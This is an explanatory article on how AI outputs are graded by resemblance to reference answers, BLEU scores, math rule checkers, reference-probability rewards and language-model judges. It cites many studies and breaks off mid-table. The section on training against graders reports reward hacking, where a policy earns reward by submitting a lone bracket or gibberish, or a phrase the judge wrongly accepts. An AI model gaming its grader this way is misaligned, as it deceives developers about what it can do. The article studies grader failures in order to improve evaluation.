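# Grading AI outputs by resemblance to examples instead of checking them

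## What it means to grade by resemblance, and what a check would be

AI developers need to grade huge numbers of outputs. A benchmark turns thousands of answers into one score, and several training methods need a grade for every answer the model produces during training. A grader is whatever assigns these grades, whether a program, a person or a language model. A language model used this way is called a judge.

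Many graders judge an output by how closely it resembles some idea of a good one. That idea may come from a stored reference answer, a rubric (a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt), demonstrations that a model should reproduce, or a constitution (a document that states how a model should behave and why). Some judges get none of these and rely on a general sense of good work. A check instead tests the property that makes the output right. For example, a check of a sorting program would run it on some lists and see whether the results are in order.

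Grading by resemblance is popular because once somebody has written the answer key, each comparison takes almost no effort. Vendors also offer it. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* guide recommends text comparison where the output "must resemble a known ground truth answer". OpenAI's developer guide introduces graders as a way to compare reference answers with a model's answers, though the company is now retiring that product.

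### One physics question and five graders

One textbook problem is to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28.0 metres long, 8.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres deep. The answer key gives 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had people and language models mark GPT-3.5's answer of 4,198,320 newtons, which is the weight of the water alone. The key also counts the air pressing down on the water, which contributes nearly six times as much.

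Five graders could mark this answer, each with different information.

| Grader | What it receives | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap score | The key and the answer, as strings | The question, or the meaning of either string |
| Judge with a reference | The question, the key, the answer | Evidence that the key is right |
| Judge without a reference | The question and the answer | The key, or the pool |
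| Rubric, applied by a judge or a person | The criteria and the answer, usually the question | Anything that no criterion mentions |
| Measurement | The pool and the claimed number | The answer's wording and working |

If the answer key is "2.8 × 10⁷ N", a text-overlap score rates "2.8 × 10⁶ N" as nearly perfect because only one character differs, even though the answer is wrong by a factor of ten. It rates "28 meganewtons" poorly, though that answer is correct, because it shares almost no text with the key.

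Without a key, all five judges in the study (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) gave the water-only answer full marks, where the human markers gave zero. All five made the same mistake on 12 other questions out of 1,151. Every one was a one-mark numerical question, and the typical wrong answer had sensible notation and a believable size. The judges had to return a mark without written working, which may have made their marks less accurate. In a pilot with DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning before the mark reduced the error.

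When the judges had the official solution, they unanimously gave full marks to 2 wrong answers, down from 13, and the pool was no longer among them. They unanimously gave zero to 12 right answers, up from 9. That increase is too small to rely on, but it makes sense because a key also gives judges something to be strict about. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in short-answer grading. Judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference, but when they have only a reference, its gaps carry over into their grading.

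Giving the judge an answer key also narrows its job. *StudyBench* (2026), a physics benchmark, gives its judge the full official solution and the student's full solution, but tells it to decide only whether the final answers are equivalent. The judge therefore passes a right number reached through shaky reasoning and fails a sound derivation that ends in a wrong number.

Suppose a rubric gives one mark each for computing the pressure from the depth, adding atmospheric pressure, multiplying by the area and stating a unit. The water-only answer gets three out of four. An answer that goes through all four steps but multiplies incorrectly gets four, unless the rubric also has a criterion for the final number.

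Someone could measure the force by lowering an absolute pressure sensor to the floor of the pool and multiplying the reading, about 119,000 pascals, by the floor's area of 238 square metres. The result wouldn't depend on how an answer is worded. But even a real check tests only the property someone chose to test, and here someone has to decide beforehand that "total force" includes the air. A gauge sensor, which reads zero in the open air, would give the water-only figure, and the GPT-3.5 answer would pass.

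### When matching an answer is nearly a check

Resemblance and checking are two ends of a range, and matching a final answer can fall almost anywhere on it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to see why. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question, and *R* the response. The response is correct if *R* ∈ *A*. A matcher instead tests whether *R* ≡ *a*, where *a* is the single answer in the key. The two tests agree if *a* is in *A*, every other answer in *A* is a rewording of *a*, and the matcher can recognise rewordings.

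When all of that holds, matching works very well. On maths problems, DeepSeek V3's agreement with the benchmark's rule checker was 0.98 when it was given the answer key and 0.72 when it wasn't, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The rule checker, which served as the truth, compares answers with the same key, so the 0.98 shows that the model is good at matching. It shows that the model is good at judging correctness only as far as the key is correct.

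Answer keys are sometimes wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. One question asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The key gave −√2, which is impossible because neither quantity can be negative. The model had correctly answered 2 − √2. Judges are poor at catching such errors because they tend to defer to the key. When Yeadon and colleagues gave five judges false solutions, the judges' combined error was 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% when they had no solution.

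The second condition fails when a question has several right answers, or when it leaves out something needed to determine the answer. Another question in the physics audit asked for the energy of a model magnet without giving the formula for it, and two common conventions lead to results that differ by a factor of four. The pool is a milder case. *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that whether two answers are equivalent can depend on assumptions the question never states. Such questions are common enough to limit where matching applies. When Chandak and colleagues turned two multiple-choice benchmarks into open questions, they had to throw out more than half of the items to keep only those with one specific answer.

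A direct check is sometimes easier than matching. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph, a set of points joined by lines, containing a cycle. A checker can follow the lines until it returns to a point it has already visited. A matcher has to work out whether the graph is the stored one with its points renamed, which is a harder computation. It would also reject a square, which is a correct answer, if the stored graph were a triangle.

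The remaining task, recognising a rewording, is harder than it sounds. One grader in the physics audit gave zero to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had (√6/18)P, the same quantity. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave four common maths checkers rewrites that were equal to the key by construction, and the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. A trailing full stop could cause a rejection. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. Real answers will not contain these rewrites in the same proportions, so the percentages do not measure how far off a given benchmark score is.

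In the physics audit, physicists examined 250 questions from four benchmarks on which the graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. They attributed 143 of the rejections to a faulty question or key, 95 to a grader that failed to recognise a right answer, and 12 to the model's own mistakes. These attributions required judgement, and reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 cases that two of them read, so a third review settled those. Still, a very large number of attributions would have to change before the model's mistakes became the main cause of the rejections.

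Better comparison rules bring a matcher closer to checking. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, converts units before comparing answers and accepts any value within a set band. It treats the gray and the sievert as different quantities, although both reduce to joules per kilogram, because the gray measures absorbed radiation and the sievert weights it by biological harm. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), some answers are small programs, and the grader runs them on test cases that physicists picked. The grader still compares each program with an expert's answer, but it compares what the program does rather than its text.

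### Counting the two kinds of mistake

A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two. Suppose 100 students answer the pool question, 60 of them correctly, and a grader gives these verdicts:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 54 | 8 |
| Grader rejects | 6 | 32 |

The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, 54/60 or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 8/40 or 0.20. The grader's discrimination, also called Youden's index, is the first rate minus the second, 0.70. At zero, the grader accepts equal shares of right and wrong answers, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart. Below zero, it accepts a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, the sign of this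 number determines whether an AI model learns, stalls or gets worse.

A grader can have high accuracy even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If 90 of the 100 answers are right, a grader that accepts every answer is correct 90% of the time.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) has a real table of this kind, for a judge that marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Of all the answers, the judge accepted 61.2% that were right and 0.9% that were wrong, and rejected 10.8% that were right and 27.1% that were wrong. The true positive rate is therefore 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, the false positive rate is 0.9/28.0, or 0.03, and discrimination is 0.82. The overall agreement of 88.3% does not show that nearly all the judge's mistakes were rejections of right answers. Two of the paper's authors, who also had the official answer in front of them, decided which answers were right.

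The physics audit, by comparison, fills in only the bottom row. Its reviewers looked at rejected answers, which can reveal a low true positive rate but not how many wrong answers the graders accepted.

Marks on a scale can be as uninformative as a bad yes or no. Yeadon and colleagues also had the five judges mark physics essays out of 100. When given five sample scripts with their marks, the judges' average came within 3.2 marks of the average human mark, down from 13.4 without any guidance. Human markers differed from one another by 6.8. But the judges' ranking of the scripts had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human ranking. The judges had learned what marks usually look like. The human markers' rankings hardly agreed with one another either (0.05), so there may have been no order to find.

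### What changes when a model trains against the grader

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the cases so far, the grades change the model that writes the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual loop. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to one question, say eight, and the grader gives each a 1 or a 0. An update then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable, and the loop repeats with the next question. The update uses only the scores, so if the grader accepts two of the eight answers, one right and one wrong, both become more probable.

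Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure, or while making it worse. It doesn't require intent, despite the word "hacking". The policy happens to produce a wrong answer that the grader accepts, the training update makes similar answers more likely, and the grader accepts some of those too.

A grader with an excellent false positive rate can still fail in training, because the rate depends on which answers it grades, and training changes those answers. Suppose a judge accepts 2 out of every 100 wrong answers in a stored set, and those 2 are the only ones that open with a certain phrase. On questions the policy cannot solve, only the phrase earns reward, so the policy learns to use it more often. Once every answer opens with the phrase, the false positive rate is 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed. If the judge's mistakes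 were random, the policy would have no such phrase to learn, and the errors would mostly slow training down.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran into this with a small judge that they had fine-tuned to compare maths answers with a key. The judge re-graded any answer that a rule checker rejected. On stored answers that the rule checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of right answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, against it. After about 450 rounds the reward rose sharply, while the grades that GPT-4o gave to samples of the same policy's answers, as an outside audit, fell. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish. GPT-4o was also comparing answers with the key,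 so the audit relied on a stronger matcher, but a bracket is plainly not the answer to a maths problem. In the same setup, the judge without the fine-tuning held up to the end of training, even though it had done worse on both measures on the stored answers.

A lone bracket does not even look like an answer. The pool answer is a more common danger because it has a plausible size and the right unit, but leaves out the air. It is a superficial copy that has the usual features of right answers without the one that makes them right. For any grader that works by resemblance, the question is when it rewards such a copy, and whether a model in training can learn to produce more of them.

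## Matching an output to a reference answer by text or rule

The simplest way to compare an output with a reference answer is to count the words they share. BLEU, a score introduced in 2002 for machine translation, does this with a short formula and no language model. Researchers have long criticised BLEU for agreeing poorly with human judgement, so it was surprising in 2025 when chat models trained on BLEU scores did about as well as models trained on a much more expensive grader.

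### How BLEU turns shared words into a score

BLEU cuts the output and the reference into runs of *n* consecutive words, called n-grams, usually for *n* from 1 to 4. For each *n*, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it, so "water water water" gets one match out of three if the reference has "water" once. The score combines the precisions:

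BLEU = BP × exp(Σ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

The weights *w*ₙ are normally equal and add up to 1, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the precisions. The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the output's length *c* exceeds the reference's length *r*, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. Without the penalty, the output "the tank" would score 1 against any longer sentence that contains it. If that sentence has seven words, the penalty cuts the score to exp(1 − 7/2), or about 0.08.

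Suppose the reference is "the tank holds 40 litres of water" and the score uses only single words and word pairs.

| | "the tank holds 14 litres of water" | "its capacity is 40 L" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 6 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Matching word pairs | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.67 |
| Score | √(6/7 × 4/6) ≈ 0.76 | 0 |

The wrong answer fails to match the reference on one word and two word pairs. The right answer shares only "40" with the reference, so its precision for pairs is zero, which makes its whole score zero. If the score used runs of up to four words, the wrong answer would score zero too, because every run of four in a seven-word sentence includes the fourth word, which is the wrong number. Implementations often replace such zeros with small values, but the wrong answer would still score higher than the right one.

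BLEU can use several references, and an n-gram then counts as a match if any of them contains it. Adding "its capacity is 40 litres" as a second reference raises the right answer's score to 0.77, just above the wrong answer's, which stays at 0.76. Extra references therefore help only when someone has anticipated the wording.

### Where shared words are a good guide

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for scores like BLEU in *BLEUBERI*. They took 889 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' responses to the same instruction and pick the better one. They had strong language models write reference responses, then counted how often the user had picked the response with the higher BLEU score.

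With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer response and 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also compared BLEU with two reward models, which are language models trained on human preferences to score responses. The smaller one agreed with the users 76.7% of the time. The figure for the larger one is 75.6% in the paper's introduction but 77.6% in its analysis, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind it.

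The researchers then trained three small open models with BLEU as the reward. They picked the 5,000 instructions on which the starting model's BLEU scores were lowest, from a pool of 50,000 that were mostly writing tasks. The table gives average scores on four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. "Imitation" means training the model to reproduce the reference responses directly, for the same number of updates as the other two methods.

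| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | BLEU | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 32.1 |

BLEU came within 2.4 points of the smaller reward model in every case. The researchers also tried random rewards on the two Qwen models. The larger model gained one point and the smaller lost more than four, so the improvement did come from the references. But imitation did at least as well as BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. The results show that good references carry a lot of information, and that BLEU is one way to use it that takes little compute.

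A score that prefers "14 litres" to "40 L" did well here partly because the task was to choose between two whole responses, and one of them often failed in ways that affected many words. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The response with the right headings and the figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, while one with a wrong figure scored 0.10. Responses that share more words with a good response also tend to follow the instruction, use the right format and get the main facts right. Chang and colleagues also checked the trained 7B models' factual claims against web searches. The model trained with BLEU did better than the one trained with a reward model on two of three question sets and about equally well on the third.

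BLEU is also hard to game when every instruction has its own reference. No fixed phrase can match thousands of different texts, so a policy has to predict what a good response would contain. During training, Qwen2.5-3B came to begin 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contain that word, so BLEU is unlikely to have caused the habit. The runs lasted only 1,250 updates, so it remains unclear whether a policy would learn to game BLEU with more training. Earlier attempts to train on BLEU often produced worse text.

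The results depend heavily on the source of the references. With a single reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, agreement with users fell to 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer response. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, also did badly. In a smaller training run, they raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score only from 34.3 to 34.6, while the dataset's own references raised it to 45.3. This is probably because Gemini's references were too long. They averaged about 670 tokens (the words and word pieces that language models read and write), but the model being trained could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty would have been hard to avoid.

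Across 18,219 conversations sorted by subject, BLEU agreed especially poorly with users on maths and reasoning, probably because equal expressions can look very different. The tank question is a similar case, because its answer depends on one number and the surrounding words don't show whether that number is right.

### Rule checkers for mathematics

Rule checkers ignore the surrounding words and compare only the final answer, in three steps. Suppose the key is 1/2 and an output ends with "so the probability is" and then 0.50 in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer. The checker first extracts "0.50" from the box. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, currency signs and formatting commands. Finally, it tests whether the answer is equivalent to the key by comparing the two strings, which differ, and then their numerical values, which match. If neither comparison succeeds,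 some checkers use a computer algebra program to test whether the two expressions simplify to the same form, as 1/√2 and √2/2 do.

All three steps can go wrong, and even the easy ones cause many of the errors. In the audit of four checkers described earlier, Xin found that spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of one checker's failures on rewrites it should have handled. Two settings of the same software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Acceptance rates for boxed answers ranged from 0% to 75.1%, because some checkers rely on another program to remove the box first. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a widely used benchmark, by up to 10 points.

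The checker that uses computer algebra was right about every rewrite it judged, but it crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the rewrites. If a training system records a crash as a zero, the policy loses the reward just as it would after a wrong rejection.

Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on answers that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, gave to questions from four maths datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions they accepted less than 60% of the correct answers, since answers there include units, names and phrases that nobody has written rules for.

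The 99% is a precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right, and the false positive rate can be well above 1%. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the checker accepts 774 of those answers, or 86%. With a precision of 99%, the checker also accepts about 8 of the 100 wrong answers, which is a false positive rate of 8%. Still, far more of the errors are wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. This is the main attraction of rule checkers in training, because a policy finds few wrong answers that earn a reward.

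Checkers wrongly reject a larger share of correct answers from better models. Huang and colleagues found that one checker accepted on average 92% of the correct answers from two reasoning models, and a larger share from weaker models. They attribute the difference to harder questions that only the stronger models can solve, whose answers tend to be more complicated and so easier to misread. This can make progress look smaller than it is. If one model is right on 80% of questions and the checker accepts 95% of its correct answers, it scores 76%. A model that is right on 90% but has only 86% of its correct answers accepted scores about 77%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy appears as little more than one point.

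When a correct answer is wrongly rejected during training, the policy gets no reward for it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. In the same line of work, repairing such rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. The harm is real but modest compared with the failure in the previous section, where the judge ended up rewarding a lone bracket.

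### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Rule checkers need short answers in a familiar notation, so they can't grade most questions in law, medicine or history. Two methods from 2025 use no checker and instead measure the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy reads a question *x* and writes its reasoning *z*. The training program then inserts the reference answer *y*\* where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer, π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*), which should be high if the reasoning leads towards that answer.

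When there is only one correct string, this gives the same reward on average as exact matching. An exact matcher pays 1 if the policy's answer *y* is identical to *y*\* and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, the average payment is

Σ π(*y* | *x*, *z*) × [*y* = *y*\*] = π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*)

where the square bracket is 1 if the strings are identical and 0 if they aren't. Only one term in the sum survives. VeriFree computes this average directly instead of drawing one answer at a time, which makes the training signal less noisy.

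But the equation also shows how the method treats paraphrases. Suppose the reference answer is "40 litres" and the policy has generated two pieces of reasoning about the tank.

| | After reasoning A | After reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "40 litres" | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "40 L" | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability of "14 litres" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a right answer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.5 |

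Reasoning A always leads to a right answer but earns less than half as much reward as reasoning B, which leads to a wrong answer half the time. Training may reduce this problem, because each update also makes the policy more likely to use the reference's wording after reasoning that scored well. The policy can then learn to write "litres", but this ties it to one phrasing.

VeriFree uses the reward to scale the part of the update that trains the policy to write the reference answer. Some older methods always gave that part full weight, which Zhou and colleagues suspect teaches the policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. For example, if the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference answer is six, full weight trains the policy to write "six" after an argument for seven.

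The VeriFree researchers tested how much relying on a single reference wording matters by adding equivalent correct answers to a maths dataset, and found only a slight improvement. This suggests that one wording is usually enough for short maths answers, but the result may not hold for longer answers, which can be phrased in many more ways. VeriFree's main training set includes only references shorter than seven tokens. Training on these short references raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, compared with 65.9% for training with a judge fine-tuned to compare answers. Because the test is multiple choice, it can't show whether the trained model had come to favour particular wordings.

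*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) removed the length limit by changing how the token probabilities combine. VeriFree's reward is their product, so one unlikely token can make it tiny. If a reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, even though that token may have been unlikely only because the policy preferred a synonym. RLPR uses the mean, which rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. It then subtracts the mean that the policy gives to the reference without any reasoning, so that an answer doesn't earn a reward just for being easy to guess. Replacing the mean with a product cut the trained model's score on TheoremQA, a set of science and maths problems, from 55.4 to 33.5.

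Taking the mean also reduces the penalty for a wrong number. In the seven-word tank sentence, with each word treated as one token, a policy whose reasoning has led it to 14 litres might give "40" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other six words 0.95. The mean is then 0.82, compared with 0.95 if the policy had also given "40" a probability of 0.95. The product would fall from 0.70 to 0.007. As with BLEU, most of the score comes from the words around the number. Training compares several answers to the same question, so a small difference in score can still move the policy in the right direction, but it has to be distinguishable from differences caused by style.

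The mean did well on real answers. Yu and colleagues had people mark responses to 50 maths and 50 general questions, then measured how often each reward ranked a right response above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On the general questions, a rule checker scored 0.61, a fine-tuned judge scored 0.69, and RLPR's reward reached about 0.90, according to Gupta and Joshi. The rule checker did badly mainly because it missed right answers that were worded unexpectedly.

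Yu and colleagues also count partial credit as an advantage. They argue that if the reference is 200, an answer of 199 is generally better than 1. This is true of an estimate, but if the question is how many ways some guests can be seated, 199 is as wrong as 1. When they added their reward to a rule checker's on maths data, the score on one benchmark rose by 4 points and the score on another fell by 1.

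Neither method fully solves the paraphrase problem. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword reference answers and tracked the probabilities the policy assigned to the originals and the rewordings during training. They concluded that RLPR makes a policy stay close to the reference's phrasing. Their remedy gives a bonus when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference, because they assume the two probably mean the same thing. This raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks from 50.0 to 51.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, with most of the gain coming from one set of competition problems. But the formula doesn't check whether the two answers agree, so a wrong answer in the same probability range would also get the bonus.

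### When the answer key is wrong

All these methods treat the reference as correct, even those that handle differences in wording well, but answer keys contain errors, at rates that vary widely. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites a 2021 estimate that the error rate averages at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets, and notes that errors in the key of ArabicMMLU, an exam-style benchmark, limit the score a model can realistically reach to about 96%. Error rates can be much higher in specialised datasets. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 600 questions from BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%).

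Reference answers can be wrong for several reasons. Translation can change which answer is right, as *Jais 3* notes for benchmarks translated into Arabic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found that some reference answers in a medical calculation benchmark were based on the wrong facts from a patient's notes or on facts combined incorrectly. Other questions had no answer that the notes could support, so grading against the key penalizes a model for declining to answer and rewards it for making up the expected number. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many errors to older datasets that benchmark makers copied without rechecking.

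That audit used a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious questions in the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. The method estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is, then flags questions that strong models miss and weak ones get right. Among the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the others. However, an audit that starts from models' mistakes would miss a wrong reference answer that every model reproduces. *Jais 3*, for example, examined only the questions that at least one strong model got wrong.

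A wrong answer key usually lowers good models' scores. *From Small to Large* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to check the keys of 612 medical questions. A second reviewer had to defend the published key against each complaint, and could not rebut 125 of them. This is not an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the questions were chosen mostly because leading models disagreed on them or every model missed them. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's apparent error rate fell from 13.2% to 10.1%, a drop of close to a quarter. On 94 of the questions that every model was marked wrong on, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer, and the complaint against the key was upheld for 59 of those 94. Language models did the checking and may share the tested models' misconceptions, but requiring the second reviewer to defend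 the key gave some protection against that.

The order of the twelve models hardly changed when the faulty questions were removed. A wrong reference answer that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. The ranking becomes less accurate when only some models reproduce the wrong answer. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 40 wrong reference answers, a model that answers everything correctly scores 96.0%. Another model gives the wrong reference answer on all 40, perhaps because it has seen the answer key or was trained on the same faulty source, and gets 10 other questions wrong. It scores 99.0%, though only 95.0% of its answers are right. Any score above 96% would be evidence that the model had picked up the key's mistakes. Reversals occur in practice. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query benchmarks in which correcting the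 questions and reference queries changed which methods ranked highest.

Keys that record preferences have the same problem. HH-RLHF is a dataset of paired chatbot responses in which people marked the better one. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 label errors in the dataset's test set, confirmed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three recent open models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of those pairs, and the benchmark counted each disagreement as a mistake. The correct label is harder to determine here than in mathematics. When two other language models reviewed the same pairs, they and Gemini all agreed on only 38 errors.

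In training, a wrong reference answer does more than lower a score, because it rewards the policy for giving the wrong answer each time the question comes up. Several earlier studies had suggested that this hardly matters, but one of them used supposedly wrong answers that were often correct. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the model's own failed answers to maths problems and came within 5% of the accuracy that correct reference answers gave. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those failed answers and found that 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every acceptable answer to each problem, compared the failed answers with those lists, and removed 16.4% of the data. More than half of the removals were needed because the official answer covered only one of several correct solutions, and the rest because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

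They then trained the same model again on the 12,769 problems whose keys were still wrong. Its accuracy on three sets of maths benchmarks ended 8.5 to 10 points lower than when it was trained on correct keys. A model rewarded only for putting any answer in a box did as well as the one trained on wrong keys, or slightly better. The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than it had before training.

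The wrong keys were mistakes the model itself had made, so it already tended to give those answers and often earned the reward. This makes them more harmful than randomly flipped rewards, which push in no consistent direction, and perhaps more harmful than typical human errors, which a model has no special tendency to repeat. With half the keys wrong, five training methods meant to cope with faulty rewards performed about as well as the standard method and stayed more than 3 points below training on correct keys.

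The BIRD questions are a more realistic test because people made the errors in them while building the dataset. Zhu and Kang trained five base models on the 600 original questions and on the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the originals.

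## Language-model judges that are given a reference answer

A rule checker recognises only the rewordings its programmers anticipated. A language model recognises many more, so developers now often show one the reference answer and ask whether an output matches it. But the judge's own knowledge of the subject can conflict with the reference.

### What the judge receives and returns

The prompt contains the question *q*, the reference answer *r*, the candidate answer *c* and some instructions. The judge returns a verdict *v* = J(*q*, *r*, *c*), usually "correct" or "incorrect". In a typical example, Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to read the question and the reference, explain step by step whether the candidate and reference answers mean the same thing, and finish with a 1 or a 0. They also told it not to answer the question itself.

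One question asks for an angle, and the reference answer is π/4. A rule-based checker rejected the candidate answer of 45°, but a small judge model converted radians to degrees and accepted it. The judge's prompt usually includes the question because equivalence can depend on it. For example, "180" matches "3 hours" only if the question asks for minutes.

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this flexibility helps. They collected 1,000 reasoning questions with reference answers and paired each question with one response that people had marked right and one they had marked wrong. Guessing would therefore score 50%. The table shows the percentage of responses each grader judged correctly.

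| Type of answer | Rule checker | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6 | 94.8 | 98.0 |
| Mathematical expression | 75.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| Multiple choice | 55.0 | 96.8 | 99.2 |
| Text | 51.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |

The rule checker was built for mathematics, so its failure on text is unsurprising. For a long time, benchmark makers used multiple choice to avoid grading text, but the options can give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

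Language-model judges that are given a reference answer became a practical alternative only recently. Chandak and colleagues found that older models were poor at judging whether a response matched the reference, while Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, agreed with human graders nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other. Grading this way cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options, which offsets the cost of running the judge. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, uses a judge with reference answers.

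The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues shows that the remaining errors depend on the choice of grader. On two benchmarks with rule-based graders, the physicists attributed 88 of 130 rejections to the grader. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which were graded by a language-model judge, they attributed only 4 of 98 rejections to the judge and 86 to a faulty question or key. The judge had nearly eliminated wrong rejections caused by notation.

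Judges still make mistakes when a comparison takes some work. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject correct answers that list values in a different order from the key or leave a formula unsimplified. They also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five good judges had split three to two. GPT-4o marked 72.6% of these correctly and gpt-oss-120b 87.9%. Since 709 of the responses were wrong, a grader that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%, only 1.7 points below GPT-4o. These cases were chosen to be unusually hard, but a model in training may produce many like them.

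### What a correct reference adds

Judges do much worse without the reference answer. Yan and colleagues tested twelve judges with and without it, and the best, Qwen3-32B, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) investigated where this loss comes from. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark. Six models from 2024 answered all 200 questions. Experts gave each of the 1,200 responses three grades, marking a response wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of cases on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

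Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge had already answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the experts when grading one response at a time, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
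|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
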